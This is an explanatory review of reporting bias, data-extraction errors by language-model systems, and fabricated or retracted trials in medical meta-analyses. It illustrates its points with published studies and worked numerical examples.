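The COMPare project compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes the researchers had planned, and wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials. The articles added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026). On average, the trials reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes, and the figure ranged from 25% to 96% across the five journals. Mo and colleagues apply that range to individual trials, but a single trial usually has only one or two primary outcomes, so it could hardly report 96% of them.

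Peer reviewers could catch such changes by checking the trial's registration, but many don't. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at registry information in the previous two years.

A switched outcome is particularly hard for an automated review to detect. If the protocol asks for each trial's primary outcome, the software will copy the outcome labelled primary in the article. The number will be correct, the quotation will support it, and a second extractor who reads the same article will agree. If the protocol asks for a specific outcome that the article dropped, the software will correctly enter "not reported", and the trial will be left out of that analysis. A risk-of-bias assessment may also miss the problem, because it usually assesses a specific result, and here there is none.

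### Where the missing results are, and which systems look there

Four places may hold what the journals lack:

- Trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov record the planned outcomes, and often the results as well.
- Regulators' reviews, which Turner and colleagues used, cover the trials that a company submitted for approval, including failed ones.
- Clinical study reports contain far more detail than an article, but reviewers often have to request them from a company or regulator.
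- Authors and sponsors sometimes supply unpublished results when a reviewer asks.

Automated systems mostly read journal articles. Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe searches PubMed and Scopus by default, with Embase and the Cochrane Library as options. The default leaves out CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of trials, which includes records from trial registries. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that the default search falls short of Cochrane's requirements and that the pipeline cannot reliably extract data from supplementary files, where authors often put secondary outcomes. AutoSynthesis searches five open databases of papers, and otto-SR starts with the records its users supply.

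Xie and colleagues designed MetaRigor to put a trial's registry record in the same packet as its articles and supplements, so that the software can detect outcomes that were posted to the registry but never published. But they tested retrieval only against the studies in published reviews, which cannot show whether the system finds trials that the original reviewers missed. Neither Lin and Yeh nor Xie and colleagues describe a step for obtaining regulators' files or clinical study reports, or for writing to authors.

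Part of the difficulty is practical. *No Trial Left Behind*, a web page from Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, points out that ClinicalTrials.gov records cannot be exported as PDFs, the format in which most papers circulate. Reviewers have to print web pages and combine them. Software should handle this more easily than people, since registries also provide their records as structured data.

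### Why "no bias detected" says little

Most automated systems that address reporting bias use statistics on the trials they already have. They usually use a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its standard error. Large trials cluster near the pooled effect at the top, and small trials scatter more widely below, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small trials with unfavorable results stay unpublished, one of the lower corners will be empty.

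Egger's test turns this visual impression into a number. It fits a straight line to the trials:

effect / SE = a + b × (1 / SE)

The slope b estimates the effect that a very large trial would find. The intercept a is about 0 if small and large trials give similar results on average, and moves away from 0 if small trials tend to give more or less favorable results than large ones. The test checks whether a differs from 0 by more than chance would explain.

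In the five-trial example, trials A, B and E have a standard error of 0.20 and an average log risk ratio of −0.15. The slightly smaller trials C and D average −0.25. Egger's test gives a = −2.0, with P = 0.63. Without trial E, the larger trials also average −0.25, so a is exactly 0, P is 1, and the biased set of four trials looks slightly more symmetrical than the complete set. An automated report on the four trials would state that the drug reduces deaths and that the test detected no publication bias.

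The exact zero is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but the test would be weak even without it. With the same scatter among the five trials, a would have to be about 12 in either direction to reach significance. That would require an average risk ratio of about 0.47 in trials C and D, compared with 0.86 in the larger trials. With so few trials, the test can miss a very large bias, so Cochrane's Handbook advises against using such tests with fewer than ten studies.

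Most meta-analyses are below that limit. Of the 102 published reviews that Xie and colleagues used to test MetaRigor, 87 included fewer than ten studies.

More trials help only if the bias is related to trial size. In Turner's data, the unpublished trials were hardly smaller than the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients. Asymmetry can also arise because small trials treat sicker patients or have weaker methods. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no known test could reliably detect or rule out selective reporting.

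Meta-pipe runs funnel plots, Egger's test and two related methods, and warns the user when there are fewer than ten studies. The warning is useful only if it appears in the finished review. In MetaRigor, a language model proposes whether to lower the GRADE rating for publication bias. Xie and colleagues tested this step by giving the model the comparisons, outcomes, risk-of-bias results and statistical output. These inputs would not normally reveal an unpublished trial, so a model and human raters can agree about publication bias and all be wrong.

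### Matching registrations to articles by machine

Registries offer a more direct check than statistics. A reviewer can list the registered trials on a question, look for an article on each, and compare the registered outcomes with the published ones. Doing this by hand is slow. For *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers first looked for a link in the registry, then searched Google for the trial's registration number, and finally for its title and the investigator's name. In *A web-based tool for automatically linking clinical trials to their publications*, Smalheiser and Holt (2022) call such searching laborious and uncertain. They instead use a model that ranks PubMed articles by how likely they are to report a given trial.

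Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of publication likelihood and timeliness for clinical studies*, used software to link 10,785 trials completed before 2023 to published articles. By January 2025, the software had found articles on 49.6% of the Covid-19 trials, 42.3% of the cardiovascular trials and 32.9% of the cancer trials. The researchers checked 100 of the linked articles, and more than 90% reported trial results. Because they checked only links the software had made, they could not tell how many articles it had missed.

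There could be many such misses. *Linking Trials to Publications* reports that when articles' database records don't list a registration number, other clues in the records identify only about a third to a half of the articles with high confidence. If Wang's method found two thirds of the existing articles on cancer trials, the true publication rate would be 49%, not 33%. Some of the trials without an article may also have posted results in the registry.

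For a reviewer, software that links a trial to the wrong article is worse than software that wrongly reports the trial as unpublished. Somebody will probably look for the supposedly missing article and find it, but nobody looks when the trial already appears to be accounted for.

### How well models compare outcomes

The best results so far come from comparisons within a registry. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, tested three OpenAI models on 150 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. For each trial, the models compared the last version of the registration before the trial began with the latest version, which included the posted results. Human raters found that 203 of the 1,032 planned outcomes were missing from the later version and that 431 outcomes were new. With their answers combined, the three models identified 195 of the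 missing outcomes (96.1%) and 422 of the new ones (97.9%). They also identified every change of priority, such as a primary outcome that became secondary.

With GPT-4o, the whole process took 96 seconds and cost about $0.30 per trial, whereas a person needed about 27 minutes to evaluate the model's response. The accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because the raters saw one model's answers while they worked and may have deferred to them. All the trials had posted their results, a protocol and an analysis plan, so they were probably better documented than most.

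In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 27,227 drug trials and found that 40.7% had changed a primary outcome after the trial began. The share was higher among industry-funded trials (47.7%) than among others (32.9%). At Ying's rate of 27 minutes per trial, people would need about 12,000 hours to check this many trials by hand.

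The 40.7% is a rough estimate because the model was least accurate at detecting modified outcomes, which were by far the most common change. In a test on 100 trials, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision and has a maximum of 1, was 0.67 for modified outcomes, compared with 0.88 for added ones and 0.81 for removed ones. A change is not necessarily a sign of bias, since researchers may have good reasons to alter an outcome before they see any data. Neither Ying's approach nor Bulovic's accounts for when and why a change was made, so a person still has to judge whether it matters.

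Both groups left the comparison with journal articles to future work, although most reviews use articles. That comparison is harder than comparing registry entries because ClinicalTrials.gov has a separate field for each outcome, while an article may define an outcome partly in the methods section and partly in a table.

Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested one part of this task. They gave open models pairs of outcomes that someone had already extracted from articles, and the models had to decide whether the reported outcome matched the planned one. The best combination of three models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "no match" would have been right on 79%. About one in four of the pairs that the models accepted as matching did not match, and in a review such mistakes would hide a switched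 outcome. The models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

RegCheck compares a study's registration with its article. The user supplies both and chooses what to compare. The software retrieves the most relevant passages from each, and a language model then decides whether they are consistent, differ, or contain too little evidence to tell. Each verdict comes with verbatim quotations that the user can check.

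When RegCheck finds no passage on a registered outcome, it reports insufficient evidence and leaves the user to look elsewhere, for instance in a supplement. This is sensible because language models have trouble with missing information. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well 16 models could check trial reports against CONSORT, the standard list of what such reports should contain. The models could not reliably detect omissions and often labelled unreported items "not applicable", particularly items about changes to a trial's methods or outcomes.

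Cummins and colleagues say that RegCheck seems very accurate in their own use and has caught changes that members of their team had missed, but as of July 2026 they had no formal accuracy results. Mo and colleagues wrote that month that people still compared registrations with articles by hand and that nobody had automated the comparison at scale. The 2025 and 2026 tests therefore support automated comparison within ClinicalTrials.gov, but they do not show how often a system would catch a switched outcome in a journal article.

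Even perfect matching would miss trials that nobody registered, including many from before registration became common. It may also reveal that a trial exists without revealing its result, but that is still useful. Suppose a reviewer with the four published trials learns from a registry that trial E finished years ago and was large enough for a standard error of about 0.20. If the reviewer adds it to the analysis and assumes it found no effect, the pooled risk ratio becomes 0.83 (0.68 to 1.00), with an upper limit just below 1. The reviewer can then report that the apparent benefit depends on a result that nobody outside the company has seen.

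## Wrong numbers and misplaced numbers in data extraction

Reviewers have to copy the right numbers from a trial's published results into the analysis. The extractor can enter a number that is not among the trial's results, or put a genuine result in the wrong place, such as deaths after one month in the column for deaths after one year. Misplaced numbers are harder to detect because the numbers themselves are correct.

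Xie and colleagues found both kinds of error when they traced the output of several automated systems for a review of thrombectomy, an operation that removes a blood clot from the brain after a stroke. The review needed deaths from any cause within 90 days. In the SELECT2 trial, 68 of 177 patients in the thrombectomy group had died by then, compared with 71 of 171 who received only medical treatment. OpenHands, a general-purpose AI agent, instead entered 42 of 178 and 44 of 174, which are the trial paper's figures for deaths in hospital. In another trial, RESCUE-Japan LIMIT, 36 patients in the thrombectomy group had died or needed constant care after 90 days, but Lin and Yeh's system, meta-pipe, reported 58.

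### Result identity

Every result in a paper belongs to one comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis, which together make up its result identity. The usual automatic checks test only the number. A range check accepts 42 deaths among 178 patients because that is possible, and a text search will find 42 in the paper. Comparing the result with the trial's conclusions wouldn't help much either, since the risk ratio is 0.93 with either pair of numbers. To catch the error, a checker has to read what the 42 deaths refer to in the paper and compare that with the protocol.

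The mistake matters even though it barely changes the risk ratio. The standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.19 for the hospital deaths and 0.13 for the 90-day deaths, so the trial gets only half the weight it should. A guideline panel would also read that 24% of thrombectomy patients died within 90 days, when the true figure was 38%.

Both errors carried over into later stages. OpenHands still listed the hospital deaths under 90-day mortality in its final tables. It rated the result at high risk of bias, but MetaRigor gave the correct result the same rating, so the rating did not reveal the error. Meta-pipe used the 58 in its statistics and in the material for the manuscript. If the trial's other numbers were right, this made the risk ratio 61% too high, enough to turn a true value of 0.80 into 1.29. Omissions also affected later stages. For one outcome, the general-purpose agent Codex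 extracted only one of six trials, so it had nothing to pool and produced no complete certainty rating, though a gap that large is easy to see.

Xie and colleagues ran four systems on seven reviews, from data extraction to manuscript. The share of facts in the final documents that were wrong was 17% for MetaRigor, 26% for Codex, 34% for meta-pipe and 40% for OpenHands. These facts include judgements about bias and certainty as well as numbers. In this test, meta-pipe again ran on DeepSeek instead of Claude.

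### How numbers get misplaced

Swapping the two arms of a trial during extraction inverts the risk ratio and changes the sign of its logarithm. In the five-trial example, swapping the arms of trial E changes its log risk ratio from +0.05 to −0.05. The pooled risk ratio then moves from 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01) to 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99), and the result becomes statistically significant. Trial E's standard error and weight stay the same. Its result is now closer to those of the other four trials, so Cochran's Q falls from 2.6 to 1.6, and a reviewer looking for outliers has even less reason to check it.

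*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of swapped treatment arms from a real paper. In a single pass, Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the results of IPSOS, a lung cancer trial that compared the drug atezolizumab with chemotherapy. Of 12 rows, 8 contained at least one error and the model omitted 2. In one subgroup, the median survival times were 10.3 and 9.4 months, and the model gave each treatment the other's figure. It did the same with 10.2 and 8.4 months in another subgroup. The rows for the trial as a whole were correct, so a reviewer who checked only the main result would have found no errors. Ren, Li and colleagues chose this single example to show why their own system is needed, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

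Models also take numbers from the wrong group of patients. *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, a benchmark of extraction for meta-analysis, describes a model that gave the percentage of men in the whole trial (10%) when the reviewers needed the percentage in the intervention group (5%). *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* found that, in the knee surgery papers discussed earlier, the models often assigned details of the first operation to the repeat operation, or the reverse.

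Mixing up intention-to-treat and per-protocol results can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial assigns 200 patients to a drug and 200 to placebo, and 40 die in each group. The intention-to-treat risk ratio is 1.00. In the drug group, 30 patients are too ill to keep taking the drug, and 12 of them die. The per-protocol analysis leaves these 30 out and compares 28 deaths among 170 patients with 40 among 200, which gives a risk ratio of 0.82. Both results are correct and may be in the same table.

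Some numbers appear only in a figure or a supplement. Many trials show survival as a curve, for example, and a reader has to measure the value off the plot. According to Lin and Yeh, meta-pipe has trouble with supplements, figures, and complex tables that run over several pages. When a number isn't in the main text, a system that reads only that text may enter "not reported" or pick a similar number from it.

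Missing values seem to be the most common error. They made up 87.8% of the errors in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, and incorrect values made up another 10.3%. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) separate misplaced numbers from invented ones in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*. They tested three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis trials. In the first session with the standard prompt, the models together left out 224 outcome values that were in the papers and invented 5. Another 17 values were incorrect, which Oami and colleagues define by examples such as the wrong population, time point or treatment group. A search for invented numbers would have caught few of these errors.

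### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much individual patients differ from one another. The standard error (SE) measures how precisely a trial has estimated their average, and for a group of n patients, SE = SD / √n. Papers often print one or the other after a ± sign. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists mistaking one for the other among the most common statistical errors in meta-analyses.

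Suppose five trials of a blood pressure drug each have 25 patients per group and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. Compared with placebo, the drug lowers blood pressure by 1, 0, 2 and 1 mmHg in the first four trials and by 6 mmHg in the fifth. The fifth paper reports the standard error of each group's average, which is 10 / √25 = 2, and the extractor enters this as the standard deviation. The software calculates the standard error of the difference between the groups as √(SD²/n + SD²/n):

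| | Fifth trial entered correctly | SE entered as SD |
|---|---|---|
| SD used by the software | 10 | 2 |
| SE of the difference | 2.83 | 0.57 |
| Weight (1 / SE²) | 0.125 | 3.125 |
| Share of total weight | 20% | 86% |
| Pooled reduction, fixed-effect | 2.0 (−0.5 to 4.5) | 5.3 (4.3 to 6.3) |
| Pooled reduction, random-effects | 2.0 (−0.5 to 4.5) | 2.6 (−0.5 to 5.8) |

The mistake multiplies the fifth trial's weight by the number of patients per group, 25, so that trial almost entirely determines the fixed-effect result. The random-effects result is less affected because the analysis treats the difference between the fifth trial and the others as real variation, which reduces the fifth trial's share of the weight to 33%.

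If the reviewers use Hedges' g, the mistake mainly changes the effect size. A difference of 6 mmHg is 0.6 standard deviations, but dividing it by the standard error of 2 gives 3.0, an effect that few real treatments achieve. This makes the error easier to catch than most misplaced numbers, and a program could also flag a standard deviation of 2 in a column where the others are 10. Still, some of these errors get into print. *standard deviation standard error whatever* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a meta-analysis that had to be retracted because its authors had used standard errors as standard deviations for one study.

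### Single facts and complete records

A meta-analysis needs several facts that belong together, and a model that finds each of them may still combine them wrongly. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and an open model, Qwen3-VL. They used 52 papers from five fields that report statistical associations, for instance between body measurements and eye conditions. The tasks ranged from one fact per paper to complete records. A record counted as correct only if every part of it matched. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

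| What the models had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Cause and outcome variable, as a pair | 0.26 |
| The pair and the statistical method | 0.21 |
| The pair, method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

Part of this fall occurs because every part of a record has to be right. If a model got each of five parts right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 33% of its records would be completely right. But the models also mixed up facts they had found. In tasks that asked for pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers had the right pair but reversed cause and outcome, much like swapping the arms of a trial. In the two hardest tasks, with one paper at a time, 21.6% of the wrong answers combined a correct pair with the method, conditions or effect size of another analysis.

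Small gaps in the extracted data also made simple summaries wrong. When Tan and D'Souza asked how many papers had more than 100 participants, the models gave the right number 20% of the time. Models did worse when given all the papers in a field at once than when given one at a time. Qwen3-VL's average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.28 to 0.24.

The score of 0.00 calls for some caution. For the same task, Tan and D'Souza report a recall of 0.45 in papers with up to five results and 0.32 in papers with more than 30. These recall values are incompatible with an F1 of zero, unless they matched records more loosely in that part of the analysis. They also put the combined text of all the papers in a field at about 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words), which is very short for nine to eleven full papers, so the models may not have received all of the text. The models also had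 to list every association in a paper, whereas data extraction for a meta-analysis usually targets a few results chosen in advance.

### Why the scores differ so much

Scores in other tests of extraction range from 28% to 96%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) scored the same four models on the same 91 brain imaging papers as the agreement test described earlier. Another group built an open-source system with GPT-4o, using 290 trials of a talking therapy for insomnia, and later ran the same prompts on OpenAI's o3.

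| Test | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sulaimanov and colleagues, four models | exact match | 46.5% to 56.4% of items |
| Oami and colleagues, background facts | about 80% of the information | 81.6% to 92.4% |
| Oami and colleagues, outcomes | the right numbers | 27.8% to 80.7% |
| Insomnia system, five newer trials | exact numbers, or text with the same meaning | GPT-4o 61.6%, o3 75.3% |
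| Xie and colleagues, MetaRigor | all four or six numbers of a result | 87.2% of results |
| Ren and colleagues, three models together | the estimate and both confidence limits | 85.8% of results |

The scoring rule explains much of the spread in results. In the brain imaging test, no model matched the main performance measure exactly, but the models got it right in 89.0% to 97.8% of papers when answers were scored by meaning. Exact matching gave low scores even on some trivial items. The models got the year of publication right at least 98.9% of the time but the journal's name only 29% to 34% of the time, most likely because they wrote the name differently. Oami and colleagues scored background facts leniently, counting an answer as free of errors even if it left out a fifth of the information.

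Accuracy also depends on which items are extracted. Sulaimanov and colleagues sorted their items by difficulty, and exact-match rates ranged from 88.9% to 92.9% for simple items and from 2.7% to 15.5% for the hardest ones. Sample size was one of the hardest, with rates of 57.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 4.4% for GPT 5.2. These papers contain several numbers that could pass for the sample size, so the model has to work out which one belongs to the main group. The models also received plain text without the layout of the tables, which makes it harder to tell which row and column a number came from.

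The insomnia system was much less accurate when many values were missing. One version extracted four variables at a time and searched again for any it had not found. It was 96.3% accurate on ten psoriasis trials with few missing values, but only 54.9% accurate on the insomnia trials, because it filled in about 97% of the cells that should have stayed empty. Some of the correct answers for the insomnia trials had also come directly from the trials' authors, so no system could have found them in the papers.

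The most common type of error depends on the test. Sulaimanov and colleagues found that omissions made up only 3% to 11% of errors. But in the two benchmarks mentioned earlier, most errors were omissions. Exact matching probably causes much of this difference, because it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a wrong value.

Scores for complete results are the most relevant to a meta-analysis, because one wrong number spoils a result. MetaRigor's 87.2% and Ren's 85.8% are close, even though they come from different systems, models and trials.

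MetaRigor's errors also tended to cluster. Before a final check of its sources, it had 760 of 828 numbers right, and the 68 wrong or missing numbers belonged to 21 of the 195 results. An average of about three per faulty result would be expected if the system missed whole results or took them from the wrong row, rather than miscopying single digits.

### Defining the result in advance

The most direct remedy is to define each result before extraction starts. MetaRigor pairs each study with each target, where a target is one comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. The model first records the results that a paper reports, each with its own identity, and then checks whether each one matches the target. A written task definition prohibits using results from another time point or population, or filling gaps from memory. If the right result is unclear, the model must leave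 the question unresolved.

Xie and colleagues removed the written definition to test its effect. Their reference standard contained 195 results from ten reviews. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. A result is complete if it has all its numbers, and wrong if it does not match the reference standard.

| Version of MetaRigor | Complete results | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
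| Without the written task definition | 202 | 162 | 40 |
| Full system, before the source check | 209 | 174 | 35 |
| Full system | 199 | 170 | 29 |
| Full system with GPT-6.1 Terra | 144 | 134 | 10 |

The full MetaRigor system got 8 more results right and 11 fewer wrong than the version without the written definition. This gain is modest, and some of it could be chance because it comes from a single test on ten reviews. Every system received the list of targets, so the test does not show what happens when a model has to guess which result the reviewers want. Codex, which had the list but not MetaRigor's other safeguards, got 165 results right, almost as many as MetaRigor.

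The last row shows that the best system depends on which errors matter most. The first three versions ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, MetaRigor made about a third as many wrong entries but found 36 fewer correct results, so its F1 fell from 86% to 79%. Reviewers worried about silent errors might still prefer Terra if the system marks the results it did not find as missing and someone then looks for them.

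### Linking each number to its source

A provenance link records the exact passage or table an extracted value came from. MetaRigor stores the document, the location and the retrieved text, and a program confirms that the location exists and is among the permitted sources. If any number in a result lacks a valid link, the system rejects the whole result.

The check removed 6 wrong results and 4 correct ones, raising F1 only from 86.14% to 86.29%. All 29 remaining wrong results had valid links. The version without the written task definition made more mistakes, but it provided links for almost the same share of numbers (95.4%, compared with 95.7%). Xie and colleagues state that a valid link does not prove that the text supports the value. In the SELECT2 case, a link to the 42 hospital deaths would have led to a real passage containing the right number.

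The links are more useful to people. Someone who follows the link and reads that the 42 patients died in hospital can spot the mistake without searching the whole paper. *AutoForest* (2026) describes a system with a similar aim, in which the model generates an explanation of how it found each study's numbers and the user can correct them. An explanation is weaker evidence than the passage itself, because a model that confuses two time points may also produce a convincing explanation for its choice.

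### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Code can calculate risk ratios, convert standard errors into standard deviations and apply fixed rules more reliably than a language model. It prevents mistakes after extraction but does not correct misplaced numbers, so if the death counts are wrong, the risk ratio will be too. MetaRigor's extraction test had no version without code, so its evidence comes from later stages of the review. When Xie and colleagues had the model, rather than a program, apply the risk-of-bias rules, the number of correct overall ratings fell from 20 to 6 out of 32 results, and the number of high-risk results recognised fell from 9 to 2 out of 13.

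Code helps only if the model cannot replace its results. In a test where a model rated certainty without the written task definition, it used a calculator eight times. The calculator gave the correct rating each time, but the model replaced four of these ratings with wrong ones in its final answer. In one case, it rated imprecision as not serious because the confidence interval excluded the null value, without applying the rule about whether the trials had enough patients.

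### Extracting more than once

Several systems read the same paper more than once. *LUMEN* (2026) describes one that extracts data in three passes. In one of its test reviews, the three-pass version produced an analysis that could be pooled, but two single-pass versions did not. LUMEN's pooled estimates pointed in the same direction as the published ones, but this is a weak test of extraction, because an error can leave the direction unchanged and still change whether the result is significant, as swapping the arms of trial E does.

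Asking a model to find problems in its own answer can reduce errors or add them. In Oami's first session, it cut outcome errors from about 142 to 80 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but raised them from 77 to 91 for ChatGPT-4o and from 31 to 47 for Claude 3 Sonnet. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at correcting themselves.

Ren and colleagues combine repeated extraction with human review. Their system fills in a table and then rereads the paper over three rounds. It labels each entry with high, medium or low confidence based on how consistent its answers were. People check the medium and low entries, as well as high-confidence entries from risky sources, such as blurry figures or trials whose main paper and later follow-up give different values.

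In a test on 30 cancer trials, 690 of 804 entries were exactly right before human review. Of the 741 high-confidence entries, 71 were wrong, and 50 of these came from risky sources. If reviewers correct every error in the entries flagged for low confidence or a risky source, 783 of the 804 will be right. The workflow doesn't flag the other 21, which are wrong but have high confidence and no source warning.

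## Fabricated and paper-mill trials in the pool

Checking a review against its sources cannot reveal that a trial never took place, because the review may match the trial's published report. One Cochrane review found that high doses of the drug mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. According to *Cochrane: the unfinished symphony of research synthesis*, the reviewers rewrote the review after an investigation could not confirm that three of the included trials had taken place.

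Reviewers who assess risk of bias assume that the trial and its data are real. In a trustworthiness assessment, they check whether this is true. A trial can do well on the first assessment and badly on the second, because someone who invents a trial can also invent good methods for it. Central randomisation, identical placebo tablets and complete follow-up are easy to claim, so a fabricated trial may get a better risk-of-bias rating than a real one with the usual dropouts.

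Suppose the five-trial example gains an invented trial F, with a log risk ratio of −0.60 and a standard error of 0.20. The weights add up to 132 and the weighted effects to −34.25. The pooled risk ratio moves from 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01) to 0.77 (0.65 to 0.91), and P falls from 0.06 to 0.003. The statistics give little reason to suspect F. Its risk ratio of 0.55 is the lowest of the six, but Cochran's Q is 6.1 against an expected 5, which is ordinary variation. A random-effects analysis gives nearly the same answer, 0.77 (0.64 to 0.93). The certainty rating may even rise, because the interval no longer includes 1, which gives reviewers less reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision.

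### How many trials are false

The best-known figures come from *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020). Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at that journal, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, the researchers also supplied a spreadsheet of individual patient data.

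| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

"False data" included copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations. Carlisle called a trial a zombie if he thought its false data were bad enough to justify retraction, whether the cause was dishonesty or incompetence. The 26% is therefore one editor's judgement of the share of trials that were fatally flawed, and it may include honest mistakes.

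The 26% comes from a selected group of trials, so it can't be taken as the rate among trials in general. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something looked suspicious. After that, the journal requested them routinely, but only from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts. The 8% for all trials is probably too low, since most of the 526 came without a spreadsheet.

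Before the change of policy, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%), and afterwards in 61 of 212 (29%). The true rate is unlikely to have risen sevenfold within months, so Carlisle had probably missed most of the false data in the earlier trials because it couldn't be seen in the manuscripts. Systematic reviewers usually have only the published paper, so they are in the same position as Carlisle before the change.

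A spreadsheet doesn't guarantee detection either. Carlisle had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal had already published it, when he found copied blocks in its spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns. The blocks became visible only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, and the analysis took more than 24 hours. At least 24 of the trials with false data eventually appeared in a journal, 15 of them zombies.

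Some fabricated papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on author lists. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and as many presumably genuine ones. The model flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s.

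The 9.9% figure does not directly measure the share of paper-mill products among clinical trials, because Scancar and colleagues excluded trials, expecting paper mills to use different templates for them. A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of known paper-mill products. In two validation sets, the model correctly flagged 87% of paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in one set and 1% in the other. Correcting the 9.9% for these errors gives an estimated true share of about 7% with the 4% false-alarm rate and 10% with the 1% rate. Both estimates could be too high, because the genuine papers in the validation sets came largely from elite journals and Nordic countries, and the model may raise more false alarms on ordinary papers.

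The available estimates for trials already in reviews are higher than Carlisle's 8%. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how Alfirevic and colleagues applied a trustworthiness screen to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. They judged that 95 (25%) should be excluded, and excluding them changed the conclusions or implications of six reviews in important ways. A guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of eligible trials for similar reasons. These figures depend on how strict the screen is, and a trial that fails it may still be real.

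### Pooled results with and without retracted trials

Retracted trials are a firmer starting point because a journal has formally withdrawn them. The VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. The researchers exactly replicated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, then repeated each one without the retracted trials.

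| Change when the retracted trials are left out | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Significance gained or lost | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

In the median meta-analysis, one in six trials had been retracted, as in the example with trial F. Removing the retracted trials changed the results of small meta-analyses more often than those of large ones. In 205 of the 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so none were left to pool.

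Retracted trials had a large effect on one review of drugs against nausea after surgery. In 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, the risk ratio for nausea was 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77). Without the retracted trials, only 3 remained, and the risk ratio was 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). The lead author, Carlisle, who later became known for detecting false data, recalls including 737 trials in the review (*Can we trust the data?*, 2024). The review now carries a retraction notice.

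The 16.0% measures how often a result depended on trials that journals have since retracted, not how often fraud overturned a conclusion. Journals retract trials for many reasons. Xu and colleagues found a data problem behind 71% of the retractions, and 172 trials (13%) had a paper-mill label. Significance changed about as often when the retraction had nothing to do with the data (16.0%) as when it did (15.7%). Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its significance, as removing the sound trial E does in the five-trial example, and VITALITY had no comparison that removed sound trials instead. The analysis also could not count fabricated trials that nobody has retracted.

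### INSPECT-SR

Reviewers who want to look for such trials now have a standard procedure. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a tool with 21 checks in four domains:

| Domain | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Post-publication notices (3 checks) | a retraction; an expression of concern or similar notice; such notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency (5) | problems with ethical approval; late or missing registration; important differences between registration and article; implausible recruitment; methods too ambitious for the reported resources |
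| Text and publication details (2) | copied text or tables, or text that does not fit the study; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results (11) | patients who do not fit the eligibility criteria; implausible group sizes; implausible baseline data; conflicts between text, tables and figures; implausible losses to follow-up; unexplained changes in patient numbers; implausible outcomes or effects; impossible means or variances; errors in statistical results; other contradictions in the data; conflicts between publications on the same trial |

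Reviewers rate each domain as giving no, some or serious concerns. No formula turns the answers into a rating, but the overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain. Reviewers exclude trials with serious concerns. They keep trials with some concerns but also run the analysis without them, so that readers can see how much the result depends on those trials.

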